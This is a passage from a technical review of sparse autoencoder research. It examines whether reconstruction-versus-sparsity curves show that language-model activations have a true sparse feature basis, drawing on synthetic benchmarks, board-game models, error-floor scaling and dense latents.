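Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this kind of mixing feature hedging, a term they take from earlier work. There the cause was too few latents in the dictionary, while here it is too few active latents. The earlier kind also occurs in the two-feature case. With only one latent, a true direction has an expected error of $q + r$, while the halfway blend has an expected error of $r$. The blend therefore has the lower error if the features ever occur together.

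Feature absorption is a different error that can occur even when reconstruction is perfect. It arises when one feature never appears without another, as "dog" never appears without "animal". Suppose that 20% of activations contain an animal, and that a quarter of those animals are dogs. The true dictionary has one latent for "animal" and another for "dog", and both are active for dogs, so together they contribute 0.25 to L0. An alternative dictionary has a latent for "animal" that stays off for dogs, and another for "dog and animal". It reconstructs every activation just as well, but its two latents contribute only 0.20.

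The second dictionary is strictly better on the plot, with the same error at a lower L0. But its "animal" latent is misleading, because it misses every dog. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* notes that earlier researchers found such gaps in autoencoders for language models, and that changing the width or the sparsity didn't remove them.

An L1 penalty also rewards absorption. For a dog, the true dictionary uses two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2, while the combined latent needs a strength of only about 1.41 if the two directions are perpendicular. In a TopK design, absorption frees one of the k active latents to represent something else. All the usual sparsity rules therefore favour the wrong dictionary, and better training would make the error more likely.

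### Thousands of features in a crowded space

The 50-feature test was easy in one respect because it had more dimensions than features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in their Gemma dictionaries. About 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct width and L0, so having too few latents or too low an L0 shouldn't have caused problems, at least on average.

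In the first version, each of the 3,200 true features was active in 0.625% of activations. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features.

In the second version, the most common features were on in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered between 7% and 9%. Despite this difference, the four dictionaries would appear in nearly the same place on a plot of explained variance against L0.

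The features they did find were nearly all among the most common, because rare features contribute little to the total error. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the activity in the data, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder that left out the rarest half would therefore lose almost no explained variance.

The scores of 67% to 73% are less impressive given the earlier figures for pure noise at these sizes, where the ceiling is about 97% and a random dictionary with a simple encoder would score an estimated 68%. So in the first version, three of the designs scored about what a random dictionary would be expected to score on noise, and their latents were about as unrelated to the true features as a random dictionary's would be.

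The high ceiling also makes this test harder than the Gemma case. When almost any point is close to some sum of 20 latents, the true sum is hard to distinguish from false ones. The ceiling was 73% for the Gemma dictionaries with an L0 of 160, so the true sum should be easier to distinguish there. Designs that fail in 100 dimensions therefore may not fail as badly in 2,304.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every activation, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. They may be right, but it is odd that a strict limit helps when the true number of active features varies. About half the activations have more than 20 active features, and the two-feature derivation predicts some blending in those activations. The blending was probably slight because the features were independent and rare, so any particular pair almost never occurred together.

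### A larger benchmark

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the synthetic data more like what they expect in a language model. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 on at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and many are correlated. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, where a feature can be on only if its parent is. Features with the same parent can't be on together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

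They trained five designs with 4,096 latents each. They deliberately used too few latents to cover all the features, because they think dictionaries for language models are always too narrow as well. For each latent, they measured how closely its direction matched a true feature and how well its activity predicted when that feature was on.

Matching Pursuit chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction, but its latents matched the true features poorly. The Matryoshka design's latents matched them best, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were similar to each other in both reconstruction and recovery of the true features. The ranking on the usual sparsity–reconstruction plot was therefore nearly the reverse of the ranking by recovery, at least at the top. This ordering persisted when the researchers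 varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy.

Even the Matryoshka latents detected features imperfectly, with a best F1 score of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects.) Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information in an accessible form, but the autoencoders failed to separate it out.

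Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which packs the features more tightly. As the number of dimensions fell, the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well. The researchers conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

The null calculation for equal-variance noise supports this. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, the ceiling is about 23% in 1,536 dimensions, 41% in 768 and 80% in 256. In a small space, it is much easier to fit data without finding any structure, and a more thorough encoder can do so more effectively. A better encoder can therefore raise the curve while making it worse evidence of a sparse basis.

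Stronger correlations had a similar but milder effect. They increased explained variance and slightly lowered the F1 scores, as expected if the autoencoders were merging features that often occur together, which saves latents.

### Near-perfect reconstruction, with and without recovery

Two smaller studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In September, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reported that none of 200 training runs fully recovered the features. The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. On average, four to eight were active at once, depending on how many could appear only with a parent feature. The autoencoders used the original L1 design.

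Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with explained variance above 99.8% in every setting by a rough calculation from the published errors. But with a cosine of 0.95 as the threshold for a match, the average share of features with their own matching latent was at most 3.6% in any setting. The typical feature's best match had a cosine between about 0.5 and 0.7. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing in the one setting tested. None of a further 3,300 runs, which used a more common training method and covered many more settings, recovered all the features.

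These dictionaries weren't sparse, though. They had about 75 to 123 active latents per activation in a space of only 64 dimensions, which makes reconstruction trivial. Near-perfect reconstruction alone therefore proves nothing, but anyone who also checked L0 would have seen that these points weren't good ones. The result is more informative about training, because the L1 penalty should have made the autoencoders much sparser and didn't, even at its strongest setting.

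The study also looked for merging, which is closely related to absorption. For two nested features, theory implies that the best dictionary combines the parent and child in one latent. No latent in the 200 runs met the study's definition of a merge, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The theory describes ideal sparse codes, but the study tested trained autoencoders, which show the errors that the objective rewards only if training gets far enough to find them. Training may have missed the best solution, or the best solution with 256 features may be different.

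*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, from July, reports the better result. It trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the activations of a toy network, which had kept 22 of 32 features and compressed them into eight dimensions. Each feature was on 5% of the time, so on average about one of the 22 was present. The table gives the results for TopK, averaged over three runs. A feature counts as recovered if the cosine is at least 0.90.

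| L0 | Squared error | Represented features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The autoencoder with the highest error recovered every feature, and recovery fell as reconstruction improved. All four L0 values exceed the true L0, and the last two also exceed the number of dimensions. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty showed the same pattern but recovered fewer features at the sparse end, 77% at an L0 of about 4.4.

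The decline may be less steep than the table suggests. When the training was repeated with stricter controls on numerical rounding, the autoencoder with an L0 of 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features instead of two or three. According to the paper, the new procedure converged to different weights, but this is a very large change in recovery for a supposedly minor difference in training. The autoencoder with an L0 of 4 had a perfect score again.

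The autoencoder recovered all 22 features by the cosine test, but it would have recovered only 20 by a test that also required the correct sign and activity. For the other two, the matching latent had a cosine above 0.999 but was never active in 500 tests with the feature present. The toy network had stored each of these two features in the opposite direction to another feature. Because the cosine test ignores sign, it matched one latent to both features in a pair, although the latent was active for only one of them.

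### What separates success from failure

The table lists the tests in which the researchers counted recovered features. For the July study, the true L0 includes only the features that the network kept.

| Test | Features and dimensions | True L0 | L0 used | Features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, BatchTopK | 50 in 100 | 11 | 11 | All |
| *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, TopK | 22 in 8 | 1.1 | 4 | All, ignoring sign |
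| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies, TopK | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 20 | 99.9% |
| Same data, other three designs | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 20 | Almost none |
| Unequal frequencies, TopK | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 20 | 43% |
| Same data, other three designs | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 20 | 7–9% |
| *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, L1 | 256 in 64 | 4–8 | 75–123 | At most 3.6% on average |

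Roughly the right L0 seems to be necessary for recovering the true features, but it isn't enough. Rare features are hard to find even when everything else is set correctly. The autoencoder's design also matters a lot in the crowded tests, and nobody has fully explained why. TopK did best in the tests that included it, but SynthSAEBench didn't include plain TopK, and TopK dictionaries trained on real activations agreed less between runs than ReLU dictionaries did.

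No wrong dictionary in these tests achieved near-zero error at the true L0, as one would expect from the uniqueness theorem. The failures had either the wrong L0 or substantial error. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders left 29% to 33% of the variance unexplained. Their synthetic data contained no noise, so a thorough encoder with the true dictionary could have explained nearly all the variance. The third premise may therefore hold for an extremely good fit at the right L0.

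Language-model dictionaries don't meet that standard, because their error is far from zero and we have at best a rough estimate of the right L0. They are much closer on the plot to the synthetic dictionaries that failed. If the error in a language model is noise, an FVU of 15% might be as good as a correct dictionary can do, but showing that it is noise would take evidence other than the curve.

### Whether synthetic tests assume too much

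One could object that all of these experiments assume what the curves are supposed to show. The researchers build the data from sparse sums of fixed directions, so the results can't be evidence that language model activations have the same structure.

The objection is right about the second premise, but the third only concerns which dictionary fits if a true one exists. Synthetic data are a fair way to test that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and treat SynthSAEBench as a best case. They argue that if a design fails when features really are directions, one can't expect it to work in a language model, where this may be only partly true.

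That argument is reasonable for the general problem but weaker for any particular score. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur or how they are correlated, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess these properties. Real features might also be easier to separate than random directions, which Engels and colleagues found to be a poor substitute for language-model activations in their tests. So a 9% recovery rate in a synthetic test isn't an estimate of the rate in Gemma.

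The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in autoencoders trained on real activations, including the contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. This is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble the real activations in relevant ways. The evidence would be stronger if data without sparse features failed to produce the same patterns, but the paper includes no such test.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and their training, not in the hypothesis that features are directions. Their experiment supports only the claim about the autoencoders and their training. Autoencoders that fail on ideal data would also fail on language models if the hypothesis were true, but if it were false, they might fail there for a second reason. Neither poor results in language models nor good curves can therefore be strong evidence about whether the hypothesis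 is true.

### Networks trained on board games

Using a trained network in which some features are known avoids part of this objection. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, but the moves determine the position of every piece. Facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", are therefore natural candidate features, and researchers can check whether a latent tracks each one.

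Karvonen and colleagues used these lists to grade autoencoders. They also introduced a training method called p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty so that it depends less on the size of the scores and more on how many latents are active. P-annealing improved results on both the new measures and the older ones, which don't use known features, so better results on the usual measures can accompany better recovery. Matching Pursuit is a clear counterexample in SynthSAEBench, but the two findings needn't conflict. P-annealing's gains came from a better penalty, whereas Matching Pursuit's came from an encoder that could exploit accidental overlaps.

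*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* also reports results for autoencoders trained on copies of the networks with random weights. The best of these were substantially worse at tracking the board than the best autoencoders from the trained networks. Heap and colleagues found much less difference between trained and random networks on text, but they checked only whether a latent had a good description and whether the reconstruction was close. A random network can preserve the identity of the latest move, which is enough for some latents with clear descriptions. Working out where the pieces are takes a calculation over the whole game, which random weights are unlikely to perform.

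So at least some latents correspond to something these networks learned. But in a comparison added after the paper's submission, the raw values of the Othello network's neurons also tracked the board quite well, which suggests that individual neurons already represented some of the board. A test of the autoencoder should therefore compare it with those neurons as well as with a random network.

People also choose the list of known features, and their list may not match the features the network uses. For example, an Othello network might represent whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black. An autoencoder that found the network's own feature would then get a low score for missing the one on the list. In a chess network, a latent could accurately track "there is a knight on F3" because it responds to a common opening that puts a knight there. A high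 score therefore shows that the latent carries the information, but not that the network uses the latent's direction to work out the next move.

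## What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary with an FVU of 15% misses about a seventh of the variance in the activations. The fourth premise of the argument from the curve is that this missing part, the residual, is noise or features the dictionary hasn't learned yet. If so, the sparse account of the activations could still be complete in principle, and wider dictionaries would bring it closer to completeness. Researchers often call the residual "dark matter", and some have studied it directly.

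### Error levels off as width grows

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped falling, using several widths $n$ and numbers of active latents $k$. They then fitted one formula to the results:

$$\text{FVU} = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

For a fixed $k$, the first term is a power of the width $n$ and shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The second term doesn't depend on width, so it sets a floor. With the published coefficients, the formula becomes $0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.16}$ for 32 active latents and $0.16 + 3.07\,n^{-0.28}$ for 512. The table shows what this implies.

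| Width | FVU, 32 active latents | FVU, 512 active latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The lower rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues didn't have the computing power to train even their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence.

The formula for reconstruction error fitted much better with a constant floor than without one. The researchers hadn't expected a floor, because an unlimited dictionary can reconstruct anything. They suspect that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured are close to Gaussian noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian data with 32 active latents. The error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the width of the dictionary, compared with $n^{-0.26}$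 for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. Making the dictionary ten times as wide would therefore remove about 9% of the error on noise and 45% of the error on GPT-2.

So the apparent constant may be a component that falls very slowly. If noise contributed 0.20 to the FVU at a width of 10,000, it would still contribute 0.17 at a width of a million, and it could easily look constant in a curve fitted to that range.

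The height of the floor is uncertain too. Gao and colleagues also fitted error against training compute, and that curve levels off at 0.09, well below the 0.16 to 0.20 implied by the joint formula for the values of $k$ they used. With unlimited compute and width, the two fits should agree.

### Predicting the error from the activation

If the residual were random and unrelated to the activation, nobody could predict one from the other. Engels and colleagues tested this on 329 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted their predictors on 150,000 and scored them on the rest.

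Write the error as $e = x - \hat{x}$. They first predicted its squared length from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x$$

They report that the prediction explains between 70% and 95% of the variation (its $R^2$). Their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few and last few layers. Predictions from token identity, the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss did much worse, except in the earliest layers, where token identity did best.

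Unlearned features would produce roughly this result. Suppose the residual is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features that are on. Let $a$ be the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. The dot product of $a$ with the residual is exactly this squared length.

Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction would give an $R^2$ near zero, because reversing its sign turns a high prediction into a low one but shouldn't change the typical size of the error. The measured values are therefore strong evidence that the error depends on the content of the activation. They are weaker evidence that the error consists of missing features, because an autoencoder could reconstruct some kinds of text worse than others. If it did badly on computer code, for example,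 a direction that separates code from prose would predict the size of the error.

Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different widths and found that the tokens the wider ones reconstruct poorly are mostly the same as for the narrower ones.

### Splitting the error in two

They then predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$:

$$e \approx Bx$$

The $R^2$ varied from 15% to 72% and fell as width or L0 increased. The prediction divides the error into a linear part, $Bx$, and a nonlinear part, $e - Bx$. The nonlinear part's share of the total variance is

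$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

This part of the error is "nonlinear" only in the sense that no matrix applied to the activation produces it. The network doesn't necessarily store nonlinear features there.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionary width grew at a fixed L0, although the total error fell. The nonlinear part shrank when L0 increased. In other layers it fell somewhat as width grew, but there were too few public dictionaries to be sure. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that the total error would level off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain at any width.

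### How much of this would noise produce?

Some linear predictability in a residual is automatic, so an $R^2$ of 50% may be weaker evidence of structure than it sounds. The following check is this report's own calculation, not the paper's.

Suppose activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, and the reconstruction is the orthogonal projection of $x$ onto the span of the active latents, so that $e$ is perpendicular to $\hat{x}$. Then $x \cdot e = \lVert e \rVert^2$. If the dictionary has no preferred direction either, the best linear prediction of $e$ must be a multiple of $x$. The best multiple is

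$$\frac{E[x \cdot e]}{E\lVert x \rVert^2} = \frac{E\lVert e \rVert^2}{E\lVert x \rVert^2} = \text{FVU}$$

The average squared length is then $\text{FVU}^2 \times E\lVert x \rVert^2$ for the prediction and $\text{FVU} \times E\lVert x \rVert^2$ for the error. Dividing the first by the second gives $R^2 = \text{FVU}$. The nonlinear part is the rest of the error, which is $\text{FVU}\,(1 - \text{FVU})$ as a fraction of $E\lVert x \rVert^2$.

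| Total FVU | $R^2$ of the error vector | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With equal-variance noise, $R^2$ falls whenever a change in width or L0 lowers the error, which reproduces the trend that Engels and colleagues observed. This effect alone could explain the lowest published $R^2$ values, around 15%.

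The higher $R^2$ values can't be automatic. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so an error perpendicular to the reconstruction would have about 19% of the activation's squared length, and the automatic $R^2$ would also be about 19%. For one dictionary that the paper examines closely, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the two parts of the error are about equal, so $R^2$ is near 50%, between two and three times the automatic level. If the error were noise, the prediction would also lie exactly along the activation, but the measured cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

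But a higher $R^2$ doesn't require sparse features. When variance differs across directions, an autoencoder can use fewer latents by ignoring directions that vary little, and the error in an ignored direction is perfectly predictable because it equals the activation there. Suppose a Gaussian has 10% of its variance in ignored directions and the dictionary fails to reconstruct 20% of the remaining variance. The total FVU is then 0.28 and $R^2$ is about 49%. A PCA reconstruction of Gaussian data gives an $R^2$ of 100% because its error consists of the components it discards.

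The measured $R^2$ therefore shows that these dictionaries leave out whole regions of the activation space, as Engels and colleagues also conclude. The $R^2$ doesn't show whether those regions contain rare features or dense variation.

The flat nonlinear part is harder to explain as an automatic effect. In the table, reducing the total FVU from 0.30 to 0.20 also reduces the nonlinear part, from 0.21 to 0.16. A nonlinear part that stays constant across a wide range of widths must contain error that extra latents don't reduce.

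### What the two parts might contain

Engels and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component. The error then has three sources:

$$e = \text{unlearned features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}$$

Introduced error comes from mistakes the autoencoder makes with features it has learned, such as giving a feature the wrong strength. The linear part of the error seems to contain mostly unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear part seems to contain mostly introduced error.

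To check this, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as if they were the activations, removed some latents, and added known amounts of Gaussian noise to either the activations or the new reconstructions. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. The estimates' correlations with the other noise were only 0.10 and 0.14.

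As described earlier, the check failed for sparse sums of random directions, and the noise calculation suggests why. The error in that version consisted only of removed features, yet the variance left unexplained after the linear prediction was largest at an intermediate number of removed features, and the plot was a parabola. The formula $\text{FVU}\,(1 - \text{FVU})$ gives such a parabola, and it should apply approximately because 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions spread the variance fairly evenly. So if features are crowded enough, unlearned ones can contribute up to 0.25 to the nonlinear FVU without any introduced error.

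Whether the nonlinear part consists of mistakes depends on how real features are arranged. A matrix can pick out the unlearned features if they lie mostly outside the space of the learned ones, but not if the two overlap heavily.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from the 16,000-latent dictionary. The FVU was about 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part. Latents for the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. Both differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part has fewer unlearned features, but they are small. One would need to train the same kind of autoencoder on noise with matching covariance to know how much structure an FVU of 0.59 indicates.

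They then added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately and measured the network's loss. Each addition lowered the loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. This result matters for the "noise" half of the fourth premise. A language model computes its activations from the text without adding randomness, so noise in an activation can only mean variation that later layers don't use. If the nonlinear part were noise in that sense, restoring it should have made little difference to the loss.

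### Rare features

A residual that shrinks so slowly has at least four possible explanations. They differ in what should happen when a researcher adds latents to the dictionary or allows more of them to be active.

| Explanation | Wider dictionary, same L0 | Higher L0, same width | A more direct test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare features | Error keeps falling, perhaps very slowly | Little change for features without a latent | New latents respond to new, rare concepts |
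| Dense variation in many dimensions | Error falls very slowly | Error falls gradually | Gaussian data with the same covariance behave alike |
| Curved features | Error falls slowly while latents divide up the curve | Error falls quickly once enough latents can be active to span it | Many latents have nearly the same direction |
| Encoder failure | Error may stay or grow | Either is possible | A better search with the same dictionary lowers the error |

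The fourth premise would hold completely only if the reconstruction left out nothing but rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out how rare features would affect the curve. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and each feature needs one latent. The best dictionary of width $N$ then learns the $N$ most common features, and the remaining loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

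This curve has no floor, but it can appear to have one when $\alpha$ is small. Michaud and colleagues speculatively estimate $\alpha$ from the rate at which language models improve with size, which earlier studies found to be 0.07 and 0.34. Making the dictionary ten times as wide would cut the remaining loss by 15% if $\alpha$ is 0.07 and by 54% if it is 0.34.

They also looked at how often latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries are active. The frequencies fell with rank as roughly $i^{-0.57}$ and $i^{-0.74}$, and they infer from this that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. That seems to be a slip, because the exponent in their own formula is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. Frequencies that fall this slowly would leave most of the total frequency in the rare tail, and the model's power law wouldn't apply. Latents also don't correspond neatly to features, so this estimate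 of $\alpha$ wouldn't be reliable even with the right formula.

### Curved and multi-dimensional features

A feature may need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Engels, Michaud and others that found circular representations of days, months and years in two-dimensional subspaces of language models. Replacing the values in those subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models apparently use these representations. But Shi and colleagues note that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, so the interpretation is still disputed. They also cite a study of a counting task where latents divided a curved representation into segments.

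Michaud and colleagues ask what such features do to a large dictionary. If a common feature is a circle, like the one in the earlier example, extra latents may go to ever smaller arcs of it instead of to rare features. In their model, each feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents, and the outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. If it is, the total loss falls only as $N^{-\beta}$, and the number of features found grows as

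$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features and has 11% lower loss. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

A loss that falls as $N^{-0.05}$ is very hard to distinguish from one that falls as $N^{-0.04}$, the rate Gao and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise. (Michaud and colleagues include the sparsity penalty in their loss, so the comparison isn't exact.) A nearly flat curve could therefore come from dense noise or from a few curved features that absorb most of the latents.

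The value of 0.05 comes from autoencoders trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. These autoencoders could use at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a feature could be more or less intense, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoder had apparently given each axis two opposite latents and represented every point as a combination of them.

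The second case seems more realistic, and Michaud and colleagues say that earlier work observed such variation. They call this probably the strongest argument against their own worry. If the second case applies to the circle of weekdays, four latents could reconstruct the circle well, leaving little of it in the residual. The circle would still be a problem for the third premise, because none of the four latents would be the feature.

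Evidence from real networks is mixed. If thousands of latents divided up one curve, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents have such a neighbour in several Gemma Scope dictionaries. Some dictionaries have 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues checked, each such neighbour was dead. In the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents have very close neighbours, though these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty barely discourages. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether curved features affect large dictionaries in practice.

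### Encoder failure

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from the encoder's choice of latents. They kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds up a set of latents step by step for each activation. With the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit cut total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

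*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a larger encoder error. It reports that orthogonal matching pursuit, another step-by-step method, reduced the relative length of the error by 15% to 25% compared with the trained encoder. Since FVU uses squared length, that is very roughly a 28% to 44% reduction in FVU. The dictionaries were smaller, with 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, and their unusual design restricted their directions. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but the 3% to 5% from one layer of Gemma 2 9B may not be typical.

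A lower error from a better search also doesn't prove that the encoder missed real features, because part of the improvement may come from accidental overlaps, as with Matching Pursuit in SynthSAEBench.

Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear part further by using other reconstructions to predict it. Reconstructions of the previous layer and of the two components that feed into layer 20 each predicted between 4% and 14% of it. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50%, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead because the definition of nonlinear error already includes that reconstruction. In the equal-variance noise case, the reconstruction would predict a share equal to the FVU.

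### Dense latents

The clearest evidence that activations contain meaningful dense components comes from the dictionaries rather than their residuals. Many autoencoders have latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, although training pushes for sparsity. Some researchers have treated these dense latents as a training fault and added penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training or from the activations. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed it from the activations. An autoencoder trained on the resulting activations learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before. The results were similar with 16,384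 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore seem to come from a particular part of the activation space.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Since latents can't be negative, such a pair can represent both directions along a single line. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that the best autoencoder uses one latent for a variable that is zero more than half the time, and two opposite latents for a denser one. This suggests that the pairs are optimal, whereas Gao and colleagues, who had seen them earlier in GPT-2, guessed that they were a failure of optimization, with one latent cancelling the other's mistakes. The result would also explain why dense latents are never active on more than half of the tokens.

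Reconstruction error alone wouldn't favour opposite pairs, since Delisle and Tan showed that other sets of latents can also reconstruct a single line exactly. But those sets can need two latents active at once, while an opposite pair needs only one.

Sun and colleagues also identified what some of the dense latents do:

- Some track how far the token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
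- Some affect how confident the model is in its prediction. Removing one such pair from the activations lowered the entropy of the output, mostly by changing how the network rescales its activations.
- Some, near the output, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. At layer 25, 21 latents of this kind made up 20% of all the dense ones.
- Some seem to keep track of the current topic, whatever it is. One pair switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another.

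The topic latents were tested by pushing the activations along one direction of a pair while the model wrote a continuation. A language model then judged which side of the pair the continuation resembled. For the casino pair, the judge found 4% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The direction may therefore not have a fixed meaning, which would make it hard to give each latent a single label.

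Information such as position is relevant to almost every prediction, so a network would gain little by representing it sparsely. In layer 25, 21 latents made up 20% of the dense latents, so the layer had about 105 dense latents. Each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to L0.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. But the cases they explained show that parts of these activations are dense and matter to the network. An autoencoder can represent a dense component that occupies only a few directions, but one spread over many directions would need too many latents active at once, so much of it would end up in the residual.

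### How much a floor counts against a sparse basis

A floor in reconstruction error is evidence against the view that activations are only sparse sums of features. Adding noise to that view would explain the floor only if the residual behaved like noise, and the loss measurements suggest that it doesn't. Rare features could explain some of the residual, but they don't easily explain a nonlinear part that stays constant as the dictionary grows.

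None of this is evidence against a sparse basis for part of the activation. Engels and colleagues use a version of the weak feature hypothesis, in which the sparse sum can be real while the dense component also matters. In that case the fourth premise fails, and the conclusion holds for only part of the activation.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still draws a stronger conclusion from small residuals, which is that they justify its assumption of sparsity. The residuals it lists for text and image models range from 0.13 to 0.40 with 8,192 latents. For the text model BGE-base, the residual is 0.19 with 32 active latents and 0.13 with 128.

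If these are fractions of variance, the larger residual, 0.19 with 32 active latents, is the better evidence against noise. BGE-base has 768 dimensions, and the earlier calculation for equal-variance noise gives a minimum FVU of 0.49 with 32 active latents, far above the measured value. With 128, the minimum for noise is 0.08, which is below the measured 0.13, so the comparison no longer rules out noise, although no practical encoder would get that close to the minimum on noise.

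The curve also doesn't show how large the sparse part is. At an FVU of 0.20, the latents explain 80% of the variance, but they also reconstruct dense components and can fit some noise if there are enough of them. Some of the remaining 20% may be rare features that a wider dictionary would learn. The true sparse share could therefore be higher or lower than 80%.
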